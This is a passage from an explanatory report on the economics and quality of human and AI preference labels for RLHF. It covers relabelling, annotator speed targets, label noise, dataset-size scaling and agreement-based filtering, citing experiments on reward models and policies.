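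The first of these results goes against the information calculation, which favours new examples at any error rate if they are free. At 60% accuracy, three labels on one example are worth 0.09 units, compared with 0.12 for one label on each of three new examples. Cleaning the labels probably helps more than the formula predicts because decision trees fit individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

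Sheng and colleagues also found that it matters which examples receive the extra labels. Choosing those with the most evenly split votes wasted many labels on a few examples and never returned to examples where all the labelers had made the same mistake. A better method combined an estimate of how likely the majority was to be wrong with the model's uncertainty. At 60% label accuracy, it raised the average accuracy of the trained models to 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when extra labels were spread evenly.

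Later experiments mostly support relabelling when labels are very noisy or examples are scarce. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that relabelling became more useful as they raised the share of wrong labels in a dataset of handwritten digits. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes it as vital above 20% label noise, based on a test with only 1,500 unlabelled examples. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once each if examples are cheap and workers are accurate enough.

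*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared spreading a labelling budget over more items with concentrating it on fewer, using emotion datasets in which several people had labelled each item. Spreading the budget worked better in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. A separate test measured how well a few votes on an item predicted the rest. The second extra vote improved predictions only about a third as much as the first extra vote.

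None of these experiments used preference pairs. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on reward models, with more than 12,000 training runs, counting five repeats of each setup. An existing reward model supplied the labels in place of human annotators, and was more likely to make mistakes when two responses had similar scores. The researchers varied the error rate from 5% to 38% and the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They then had each trained reward model choose the best of 500 responses, and scored its choice with the model that had supplied the labels.

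The study never varied the number of labels per pair, so it doesn't show whether relabeling is worthwhile, but it does show that a label's value depends on the pair. When the researchers used only the two middle-ranked of ten responses to each prompt, the reward models often failed to improve the choice of response. Comparing responses to different prompts helped most in these cases. The simulated annotators could compare answers to unrelated questions as easily as any others, but people may find this harder. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt had score gaps almost as small as those between the middle-ranked responses, so a buyer who pairs responses at random may be paying for many uninformative labels.

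Sun and colleagues also compared the Bradley-Terry model with a simpler method that predicts whether a response will win without considering its rival. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the simpler method generally did better when about 30% or more were wrong. What a noisy label is worth therefore depends partly on how the buyer trains the reward model. (The next section covers how much larger datasets help.)

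### Why test sets may still need repeated labels

Training can average out random mistakes over thousands of pairs, but a mistake in a test set counts directly against the model. If a reward model is right on 80% of pairs and the test labels are wrong on 16%, its measured accuracy is

0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.70

With a majority of three labels per pair, the measured accuracy would be 76%. If the buyer only wants to know which of two models is better, single labels on more pairs can still be more efficient, since independent errors lower both scores without changing their order. Repeated labels are needed to estimate the true accuracy and to find pairs where people disagree and neither answer should count as wrong.

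Tests that measure how opinions vary may need many more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the number of raters per item that made comparisons between models most reliable. With one measure of error on a dataset of safety ratings, the best number was 40 if the analysis ignored each rater's habits across items, and 100 if it included them. A buyer comparing simple choices between two responses is unlikely to need so many.

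### What speed targets do

An hourly label target rewards annotators for guessing. Suppose a careful annotator takes 2 minutes per pair and has a 16% error rate. Another annotator works just as carefully on 80% of pairs but guesses on the rest in 10 seconds. The second annotator produces 22% more labels, 37 an hour instead of 30. But the error rate rises to 23%, kappa falls from 0.46 to 0.30, and the information produced per hour falls by 22%. Labels per hour multiplied by kappa is therefore a better measure of productivity, subject to the same limits as the price per unit.

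If annotators can skip pairs, a speed target can also encourage them to choose short or easy ones, leaving the buyer with fewer labels on difficult questions.

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with target times said the targets were often too short for accurate work. The rater quoted by Casilli had 30 minutes per task before the limit fell to 15. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites a Bloomberg report that people rating Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, sometimes had as little as three minutes. The survey answers are workers' opinions, and none of these reports measured how accurate the labels were.

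Throughput measured per paid hour can also look high because some work is unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, who spent 22.7 hours a week on a labelling platform but were paid for only 14.8. For them, 40 labels per paid hour would be about 26 per hour spent on the platform.

However, slower work is not necessarily better. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text on the screen so that annotators had to move the mouse over it to read, and recorded what they read on 1,000 pairs. Agreement was lower when reading times were longer, probably because hard pairs take longer and divide people more. Agreement was higher when annotators went back to a section, which they did in 54% of trials. They also tended to skip the later parts of responses. Because nobody assigned annotators a reading speed,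 these results do not show whether more time would have improved the labels.

Two other studies found little use for timing data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea that people answer faster when they have a strong preference. With simulated response times, its method matched a standard reward model using only 61% to 83% as much data. But in the real annotation data it examined, response time was only a weak sign of how strong a preference was. A second study, by He and colleagues, had AI models predict an annotator's choices from examples of past ones. Adding records of how the annotator had used the screen often made the predictions worse, while adding the annotator's spoken reasons improved them most.

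A buyer can still use time to catch labels that were given too quickly for the annotator to have read the text. The pairs in the mouse-tracking study averaged 356 words including the prompt, which takes about a minute and a half to read at a normal speed. A 5-second answer to such a pair is worth checking, but an annotator who took 45 seconds may have seen early on that one response was bad. De Langis and colleagues excluded only the 1.9% of trials in which people had read less than 10% of the words.

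### Dividing pairs between people and AI

Because AI labels are so cheap, a buyer can have AI label every pair and pay people to check some of them. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out how many items to send to people when the goal is to estimate an average, such as how often one model beats another. An AI rates every item, people rate a random share p, and their ratings correct the AI's average. The best share is

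p = √[(AI price / human price) × M / (V − M)]

where M is the average squared difference between AI and human ratings, and V is the variance of the human ratings. For a balanced choice between two responses, V is 0.25. Suppose an AI label costs $0.01, a human label costs $1, and the two disagree on 10% of pairs, so M is 0.10. People should then rate 8% of the pairs, and an equally precise estimate costs about half as much as with people alone. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, people should rate 20%, and the saving is only 12%. At 25% disagreement the saving disappears, so an AI that agreed with people 73% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other in many datasets, would not reduce the cost.

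The formula is for evaluation, and training has different requirements. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) trained models on mixtures of weak and high-quality labels for five question-answering tasks, assuming prices of $0.10 for a weak label and $1 for a high-quality one. Buying only weak labels was best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best from $256 to $1,024, and buying only high-quality labels was best above $1,024. If each kind of label had a fixed price per unit of information, the same kind would be the best buy at every budget. The switch to high-quality labels makes sense if a large budget buys enough of them to train the model almost fully, because weak labels would then mainly add errors.

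Sending people doubtful items should work better than sending them random ones, provided the AI can identify which are doubtful. In *ACT as Human* (2025), an AI labelled the data and then criticised its own labels to decide which ones people should check. If it could find all its mistakes, an AI with 85% accuracy would need people to check only 15% of items. In practice it missed some mistakes, and models trained on the labels performed slightly worse. Checking a further 10% nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two. These tasks had known right answers, so the result may not apply to pairs on which people disagree.

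In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people verified some preference labels, and an AI then labelled new pairs using similar verified examples retrieved as a guide. This produced higher agreement than labelling by AI alone or people alone. The comparison does not establish each method's cost per correct label, and the higher agreement could partly reflect the AI repeating the verifiers' habits. To check both, a buyer could have new specialists judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the AI's labels, and include their pay in the cost per usable label.

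## How label noise and dataset size change the trained model

A buyer can use agreement rates and expert checks to estimate what share of the labels is wrong. Researchers usually study how those errors affect the trained model by reversing some labels on purpose and training on the altered data. Two experiments from 2024 did this, and their results seem to contradict each other.

### Two experiments with opposite conclusions

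Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets: HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness), UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4), votes from LMArena, and PKU-SafeRLHF. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. They report that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong, and they call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant".

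*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measures the policy instead. The researchers used DPO to train a small language model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. A larger "gold" reward model provided the labels as a substitute for true human preference, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They counted how often the gold model scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's.

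Adding 10 percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. At 45% noise, the policy beat its starting model more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are random, it lost more often than it won.

Shen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found that the trained model's performance falls slowly at first as label noise increases, then steeply. Their results conflict less than their summaries because Shen and colleagues emphasize the slow decline, while Gao and colleagues' abstract emphasizes the steep one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure of 30 points lost for 10 points of noise without mentioning that it applies only when over 40% of the labels are already wrong.

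### How flipped labels shrink the margin

Suppose a label favours response A with probability p, and an experimenter then reverses a random share f of all labels. The new probability that a label favours A is

(1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p) = (1 − 2f) × p + f

If the probability p of preferring A is 0.8 and a fraction f = 0.3 of labels are flipped at random, the probability that a label favours A is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.62. A is still preferred, but its lead over 50% falls from 30 points to 12, and the score gap under the Bradley-Terry model falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

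Held-out accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. With unlimited training data, it would not fall until f reached 50%.

Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage. As they flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities gathered around 50%. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, improved. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the model had been overconfident. Good calibration is therefore poor evidence of clean labels, since a model that predicts 50% for every pair can have no calibration error.

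The shrinkage matters more for the policy because, in DPO, the gap determines how far the policy moves from its starting point. With β = 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, a gap of 1.39 changes the odds between the two responses 16-fold, and a gap of 0.49 changes them 2.7-fold.

A developer using PPO can partly compensate for the smaller score gaps by lowering the penalty τ, because halving both the scores and the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. But flipped labels shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. When 30% of labels are flipped, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.37, a gap of 3 becomes 0.76, and no gap can exceed 0.85. The policy then gets little extra reward for an excellent response over a good one.

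### Checking the claim of robustness

The table from Shen and colleagues shows what share of its peak accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Dataset | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMArena votes | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
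| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Thirteen of the 16 figures are above 90%, but these percentages make the losses look small because a model that guesses is right on half the pairs. If a model's peak accuracy is 75%, keeping 93% of it means falling to 70% and losing a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

The lowest figure is 78.9% of peak accuracy, for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF. In a similar experiment on HH-RLHF in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a smaller model lost 17.4 points and fell to chance (50%) when half the labels were wrong, so its accuracy on the original labels was about 67%. If Llama2-7B started from the same level, it ended at 53% and lost more than four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. If it started from 72%, it ended at 57% and lost about two-thirds.

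That is not robust, although the table has only one figure for each combination, so a bad training run could explain it. Llama2-7B-chat, which is the same size, kept 92.7%. But Meta had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it may have learned from the correct versions of some labels that the experiment later reversed.

HH-RLHF also contained many wrong labels before any were deliberately flipped. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate, that rate was about 24%. Flipping 30% of the labels then brings the total to about 40%, since some flips correct an existing mistake. Wu estimates the original noise at only 10% to 15%, which would give a total of about 35%. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the noise starts at zero because the gold model defines the right answer. So flipping 30% of HH-RLHF's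 labels may correspond to a point near the steep part of their curve.

In *RLTHF* (2025), reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disagreed with raised the trained policy's win rate over its starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%, which is further evidence of errors in the existing labels.

### Why the damage accelerates

When labels on close pairs have error rate f, each is worth (1 − 2f)² of an error-free label, by the calculation used earlier to price labels. Noise therefore works like having a smaller dataset. The table shows the effect on 64,000 labels.

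| Share of labels flipped | Value of each label | Equivalent number of error-free labels | Doublings of the dataset lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | about 41,000 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 36% | about 23,000 | 1.5 |
| 30% | 16% | about 10,000 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 4% | about 2,600 | 4.6 |
| 45% | 1% | 640 | 6.6 |

Raising label noise from 0% to 10% hurts the model less than halving the dataset would. Going from 30% to 40% has the same effect as cutting the dataset to a quarter of its size, and so does going from 40% to 45%. If a model improves by a steady amount each time the dataset doubles, its performance will fall slowly at first and then sharply as noise increases, whether the developer measures accuracy or win rate.

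Results on PKU-SafeRLHF allow a rough check of the formula. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, so losing 2.6 doublings should lower accuracy by about 6% to 12%. With 30% of labels flipped, the four reward models lost between 6% and 15% of their peak accuracy. The estimate is about the right size, but it is crude, partly because noise does more harm on clear pairs than the formula implies.

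How much label noise a developer can tolerate therefore depends on how many labels it has relative to how many it needs. A developer with 25 times as many labels as it needs could in principle tolerate having 40% of them flipped, but if it had barely enough, flipping 10% would make the trained model noticeably worse.

### Experiments on newer models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, repeated the test on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, again using dialogue and Reddit summaries. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of its starting model. The average win rate of the DPO-trained models across both tasks fell from 77% to 70% when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, and to 60% when they flipped 40%.

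They also trained separate reward models and had each one pick the best of 20 responses. The win rate of these picks fell from 76% to 72% when label noise rose by 20 points, and to 62% when it rose by another 20. The second increase lowered the win rate more than the first in all eight combinations of model, task and method. In the worst case, the picks won only 43.9% of comparisons, so the developer would have done better not to use the reward model.

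Wang and colleagues reduce the damage from flipped labels by building the flipping formula into the training loss. The loss replaces P, the model's probability that the labelled response is better, with (1 − 2f)P + f, where f is the flip rate. If f is 20% and the model gives a 95% probability that a label is wrong, that label pushes the scores with a strength of 0.12 instead of 0.95. For Llama-3.2-3B on dialogue, flipping 40% of the labels lowers the win rate by 5 points with this loss, instead of 16 without it.

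The developer has to choose f without knowing the true error rate. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating it does no harm, but their proof assumes that every pair has one right answer. If 62% of people really prefer response A and the developer sets f to 40%, the corrected loss treats the other 38% as mistakes and keeps raising A's score without limit. The correction therefore works better for factual errors than for differences in taste.

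Wu's experiment shows that label noise can halve the average gap between a reward model's scores for preferred and rejected responses with little loss of accuracy. Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered the accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points, but its average gap had halved at 16% flips. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at 33%. The flipping formula predicts that a small gap halves at 25%, between the two results.

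With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model also changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy barely moved because about as many choices became correct as became incorrect, although some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. With 30% flipped, the correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.29, so even random errors made the model rely more on a superficial feature.

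Wu then used each reward model to select the best of up to 64 responses. With 50% of labels flipped, the selected response was no better than a random one, yet its score from that reward model kept rising as the number of responses increased. A developer watching only those scores would think the policy was improving. Checking the reward model's accuracy would have revealed the problem in this case, because accuracy also falls to chance at 50% flips. The test favors the clean labels, since the reward model trained on them was used to judge the selected responses.

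Noise percentages from different papers may not be comparable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaces labels at random instead of reversing them, and finds that a reward model still learns when half the labels are random. Roughly half of those replacements favour the right response anyway, so this is closer to reversing 25% of the labels. The paper also tests small errors by moving every rating one step on the scale. Average scores on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, barely changed, at 0.808 to 0.846 compared with 0.843 for the original labels.

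*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that when models train on tasks with checkable answers, having 20% to 30% of the answers wrong measurably lowers performance, and concludes that no share of wrong answers is "safe". By that standard, preference data have no safe noise level either, since Wu detected a drop in performance at 10%.

### What more labels add

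How much a reward model improves with more preference data depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues found that reward models trained on just 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF reached more than 95% of their full-dataset accuracy. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the data helped most, needed at least half the pairs to reach the same share of their full-dataset accuracy. On all four datasets in the study, larger reward models gained less from a doubling than smaller ones.

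Adding more pairs from the same dataset often didn't change the model's RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. Training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. At $1 per label, the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs would have cost $10,000 and the HH-RLHF pairs $140,000.

PKU-SafeRLHF did best on RewardBench's safety questions, while UltraFeedback did best on chat and HH-RLHF on reasoning. Much of the difference may therefore come from how well each dataset matched the test, so this result doesn't prove that PKU-SafeRLHF has better labels. Before ordering more data, a buyer would do well to train on a sample of 10,000 pairs and test the model on its intended use.

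The largest recent study of dataset size is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on them. Each of these then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the gold model scored the choice. For each dataset size M, the researchers recorded the highest gain over an average response. It closely followed

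gain = a + b × √(log M)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. This curve is very flat. Going from 600 labels to 1,200 raises √(log M) by 0.13, and going from 150,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.10. The last doubling therefore adds about three-quarters as much as the first, but takes 150,000 new labels instead of 600.

Aouad and colleagues derive the same shape from a simplified theory in which response scores follow a bell curve. A dataset of M comparisons can identify good responses only among those it covers, and the best of M draws from a bell curve rises roughly with √(log M). The theory also implies that a developer should let the policy move further from its starting model as the dataset grows. A developer using best-of-n sampling, for example, can justify choosing from about twice as many responses after doubling the number of labels. Choosing from that many with fewer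 labels risks selecting responses that the reward model overrates.

In a second version of the experiment, the gold model's labels were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The gain still followed the same kind of curve, though a little less closely. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 95% of the variation instead of 99%, and plain log M fitted about equally well. A good fit shows only that the curve kept its shape, so noise could still have reduced the gain at a given size.

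These errors are also milder than those from flipping 33.6% of labels at random. Labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model are wrong mostly on close pairs, and the share of wrong labels indicates how close each pair is. A reward model trained on enough of these labels would learn the correct reward gaps, which it could not do after uniform flips unless the developer corrected for them.

The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the largest version covered only 1,000 prompts. A buyer who collects one comparison on each of 300,000 prompts may find a different relationship between dataset size and model performance.

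### What random flips leave out

Flipping labels at random gives every pair the same chance of an error, but real annotators make more errors on some pairs than on others. Xu and colleagues suggest that errors are more likely when responses are long, the text is hard to read, or the difference in quality is small. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) likewise predicts more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

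Label errors concentrated in one kind of pair can do much more damage than the same number spread evenly. Suppose the shorter response is better in 30% of pairs, and annotators mislabel 70% of those pairs because they prefer longer responses. If all other labels are correct, 21% of labels are wrong overall. For an affected pair where 80% of correct labels would favour the shorter response, the flipping formula gives a probability of (1 − 1.4) × 0.8 + 0.7 = 0.38 that a collected label favours it, so the reward model learns to prefer the longer one. If the same 21% of errors were spread evenly, that probability would be 0.67 and the model would still learn to prefer the shorter response.

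The evidence is mixed on which labeling errors matter most. Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise, two of which put more errors on close pairs, and found no significant difference between them at the same overall noise rate. Wu, however, found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas annotators who merely find close pairs difficult would get about half of them wrong at worst.

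Most of these experiments also treat another model's judgments as correct. Gao and colleagues trained their gold model on the human preference data they were studying, so any bias it learned from the annotators counts as correct. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Human labels against simulated ones

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared human and simulated labels in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people watched each pair of short videos and voted for the better attempt, and the majority decided the label. The simulated annotator always chose the attempt that scored higher on a reward formula engineers had written for the task. Each policy learned from 1,000 labelled pairs collected over ten rounds.

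The table shows the policies' scores under the engineers' formula, where a policy trained on the formula itself scores 1.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the last round of labels | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Until the last round of labels | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

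Human and simulated labels gave nearly the same results until the last round, after which the policies trained on simulated labels performed better. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled to guide the policy once most attempts were close to the goal. Yet annotators agreed more in the last round (Fleiss' kappa of 0.45) than in the first (about 0.1).

A separate test used only the first round, in which human and simulated labels covered the same videos. Human labels did better on all three tasks. For running, they scored 1.01 and simulated labels scored 0.96, although the two matched on only 58% of pairs. If the other 42% were random flips, each human label would carry less than 3% of the information in a simulated one. Many of the mismatches were probably ties, which people could choose and the simulated annotator never did. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these ties helped, because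 the early attempts were mostly aimless and a forced choice between them would have trained the policy on a false preference.

The comparison favours simulated labels because the same formula produced those labels and graded the policies. People may have wanted a different kind of walk from the one the formula rewarded. The policy trained on human labels for walking learned to run, with both feet leaving the ground.

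*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the engineered reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset of a robot hand handling a pen, and in 55% in another. People who guessed would contradict the reward only about half the time, so the 60% rate suggests that the annotators were judging something the reward doesn't measure, though the paper treats the disagreement as noise. If so, training on more labels from the same people would make the policy do worse on the engineered reward, and perhaps better by the annotators' own standard.

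## Whether to keep only the pairs on which annotators agree

A developer with several labels per pair can discard the pairs on which annotators disagreed. This removes some mistaken labels, but it also removes pairs whose responses are close in quality, which may teach a reward model distinctions that it can't learn from easy pairs.

### What a filter for agreement removes

Suppose three annotators label each of 1,000 pairs. On 500 clear pairs, each annotator picks the better response 95% of the time. On 500 close pairs, 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other. The three annotators are unanimous with probability

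0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.86 on a clear pair, and 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28 on a close one.

Keeping only unanimous pairs leaves 429 clear pairs and 140 close ones, so close pairs fall from 50% of the dataset to 25%.

Keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree removes nearly all the mistakes on clear pairs, but a majority vote is wrong on only 0.7% of these pairs and discards none. On close pairs, the majority favours the less popular response 35% of the time, and even when all three annotators agree, they favour it 23% of the time. A developer who already takes majority votes therefore has little to gain from filtering clear pairs, and mainly has to decide whether the close pairs help or harm the model.

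### A direct test on summaries

Gooding and Mansoor tested this in 2023 on OpenAI's summarisation data, in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They built four training sets, each with 2,000 comparisons that more than one person had labelled. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels like the original data's, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons.

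The reward model trained on the spread set learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy, while the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy that writes summaries. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary by counting shared words (ROUGE-1), shared two-word sequences (ROUGE-2) or the longest shared sequence of words (ROUGE-L). The spread set again gave the best results and the lowest-agreement set the worst. The highest-agreement set had produced a good reward model, but training the policy with it did not improve ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L.

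Gooding and Mansoor explain this by arguing that people agree when the difference in quality is obvious. In the comparison that split 22 to 0, the losing summary is disjointed and ends with "Help me please." In the one that split 11 to 11, both summaries contain the same question, whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones on a road trip across the US. Once a reward model scores the better summary in an obvious pair 3 points higher, it gives that summary a 95% probability of being preferred, so another correct label produces a gradient of only 0.05 on the scores. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to reject broken sentences without learning which of two good summaries people prefer, and improving a policy that already writes decent summaries requires the latter.

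However, low agreement alone does not make a pair useful. When annotators split evenly between two nearly identical summaries, the model learns only that the two are about equally good. Annotators may also split evenly when one summary is more complete and the other is easier to read, and many such pairs together can teach the model how much people value each quality. The agreement rate does not distinguish these two kinds of pair, which may be why the lowest-agreement set did so badly.

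The reward models also learned different aspects of quality. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the model ranked the summaries in the same order as the experts, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
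| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The spread set was best for coherence and relevance, but the highest-agreement set was much better for factual consistency. The random set had the highest average across the four qualities, at 0.63, while the spread and highest-agreement sets tied at 0.57.

Gooding and Mansoor note that the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread set. Yet the two differ by 0.34 on factual consistency, so some of the other differences in the table may also be due to chance. The study covers one task, with small training sets and a policy, T5-small, that has only about 60 million parameters. ROUGE is a weak measure of the policy because a good summary can use different words from the reference. The test comparisons were a random sample, so the spread and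 random sets resembled them more closely than the other two did. The most secure finding is that the lowest-agreement set did poorly, since it came last on nearly every measure.

### How the HelpSteer datasets treat divergent labels

NVIDIA filters its preference data by annotator agreement. For *HelpSteer2*, the company and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations, including those from annotators who consistently disagreed with others.

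In the HelpSteer2-Preference filter described earlier, Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if its three most similar labels were more than 2 points apart on the scale from −3 to +3. For example, if four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar labels are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. They then averaged the three labels and dropped pairs whose average rounded to 0, such as one with labels of −1, −1 and 1. About 70% of pairs remained.

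In effect, these rules keep only the pairs on which all three retained labels favour the same response. The scale has no 0, so labels within 2 points of each other can favour different responses only if they are a mix of −1s and 1s. The average of three such labels rounds to 0, so those pairs are removed. The dataset still includes some fairly close pairs, because it keeps those on which all three annotators slightly preferred the same response.

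Annotators are instructed to choose the shorter response when the two are otherwise tied, which probably helps them agree on these close pairs. Agreement on such a pair may therefore reflect this rule rather than a difference in quality.

Wang and colleagues also weight each pair by the strength of the preference. They multiply the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". For reward models trained from scratch, this raised the RewardBench score from 91.5 to 92.7. They also expect the weighting to make training more robust to annotators' mistakes, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences.

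Wang and colleagues tested part of their filter by removing it in steps. A reward model trained on the filtered dataset scored 93.7 on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7 when they put back the 10% of pairs whose labels varied widely, and to 92.3 when they also used all the labels for each pair instead of the three most similar. Together, these two filtering steps reduced the reward model's errors from 7.7% to 6.3%.

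This is direct evidence for filtering by human agreement, but the gain is small, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report. They did not test the effect of their largest cut, which removed the 22% of remaining pairs whose scores averaged 0. In their later paper on HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench because some of its questions were flawed and the best models already scored above 95%.

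They filtered HelpSteer3-Preference in the same way. They used a reward model trained on the dataset's English parts to raise Llama-3.3-70B's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. But the paper does not compare filtered with unfiltered labels, so it does not show whether the filter contributed to the improvement.

One result from this dataset suggests that higher agreement does not always produce a better reward model. The multilingual part had the lowest weighted kappa, 0.857 against at least 0.894 for the other parts, and its preferences were weaker. A reward model trained only on that part scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test, while the model trained on the English parts scored 79.9%. But the multilingual model was much less useful for training a policy, raising the Arena Hard score only to 69.8. A different vendor labelled the multilingual pairs, and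 the prompts also differed, so agreement may not explain either result.

### Filtering by a model's score gap

A developer with only one label per pair can still use a model to estimate which pairs are close. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this with HH-RLHF in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained an initial reward model on the data, kept the pairs with the largest score gaps, and trained a new reward model on those. They then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare the policy's responses with the preferred responses in the test data.

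The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the policy's response. For the random and filtered subsets, it gives the best result among several subset sizes. The number in brackets is the share of pairs kept.

| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2 7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |
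| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% (90%) | 73.6% (60%) |

Filtering raised the win rate by 5 to 11 points compared with training on the full dataset. With 512 test prompts, each figure is uncertain by up to about 4 points either way, but filtering helped in all four comparisons. In two of the PPO experiments, training on a random subset worked at least as well as training on the full dataset, so removing many pairs did not harm those policies. A developer with barely enough data might not benefit from the same filter.

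Results usually got worse when the researchers kept fewer than 50% to 60% of the pairs. They think the reward model then learned too simple a preference, which fits Gooding and Mansoor's explanation of why models learn less from obvious pairs.

The reward models trained on filtered pairs were about as accurate on unseen pairs as the others, but they predicted preferences with more confidence. Lin and colleagues call this higher "calibrated accuracy", although the measure averages the model's predictions instead of counting correct answers. The larger score gaps that produced these predictions may have given the policy a clearer signal.

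To check whether a small gap indicates a close pair, the researchers had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4's choice matched the human label 83% of the time among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, its choices were less consistent and matched the human labels less than half the time.

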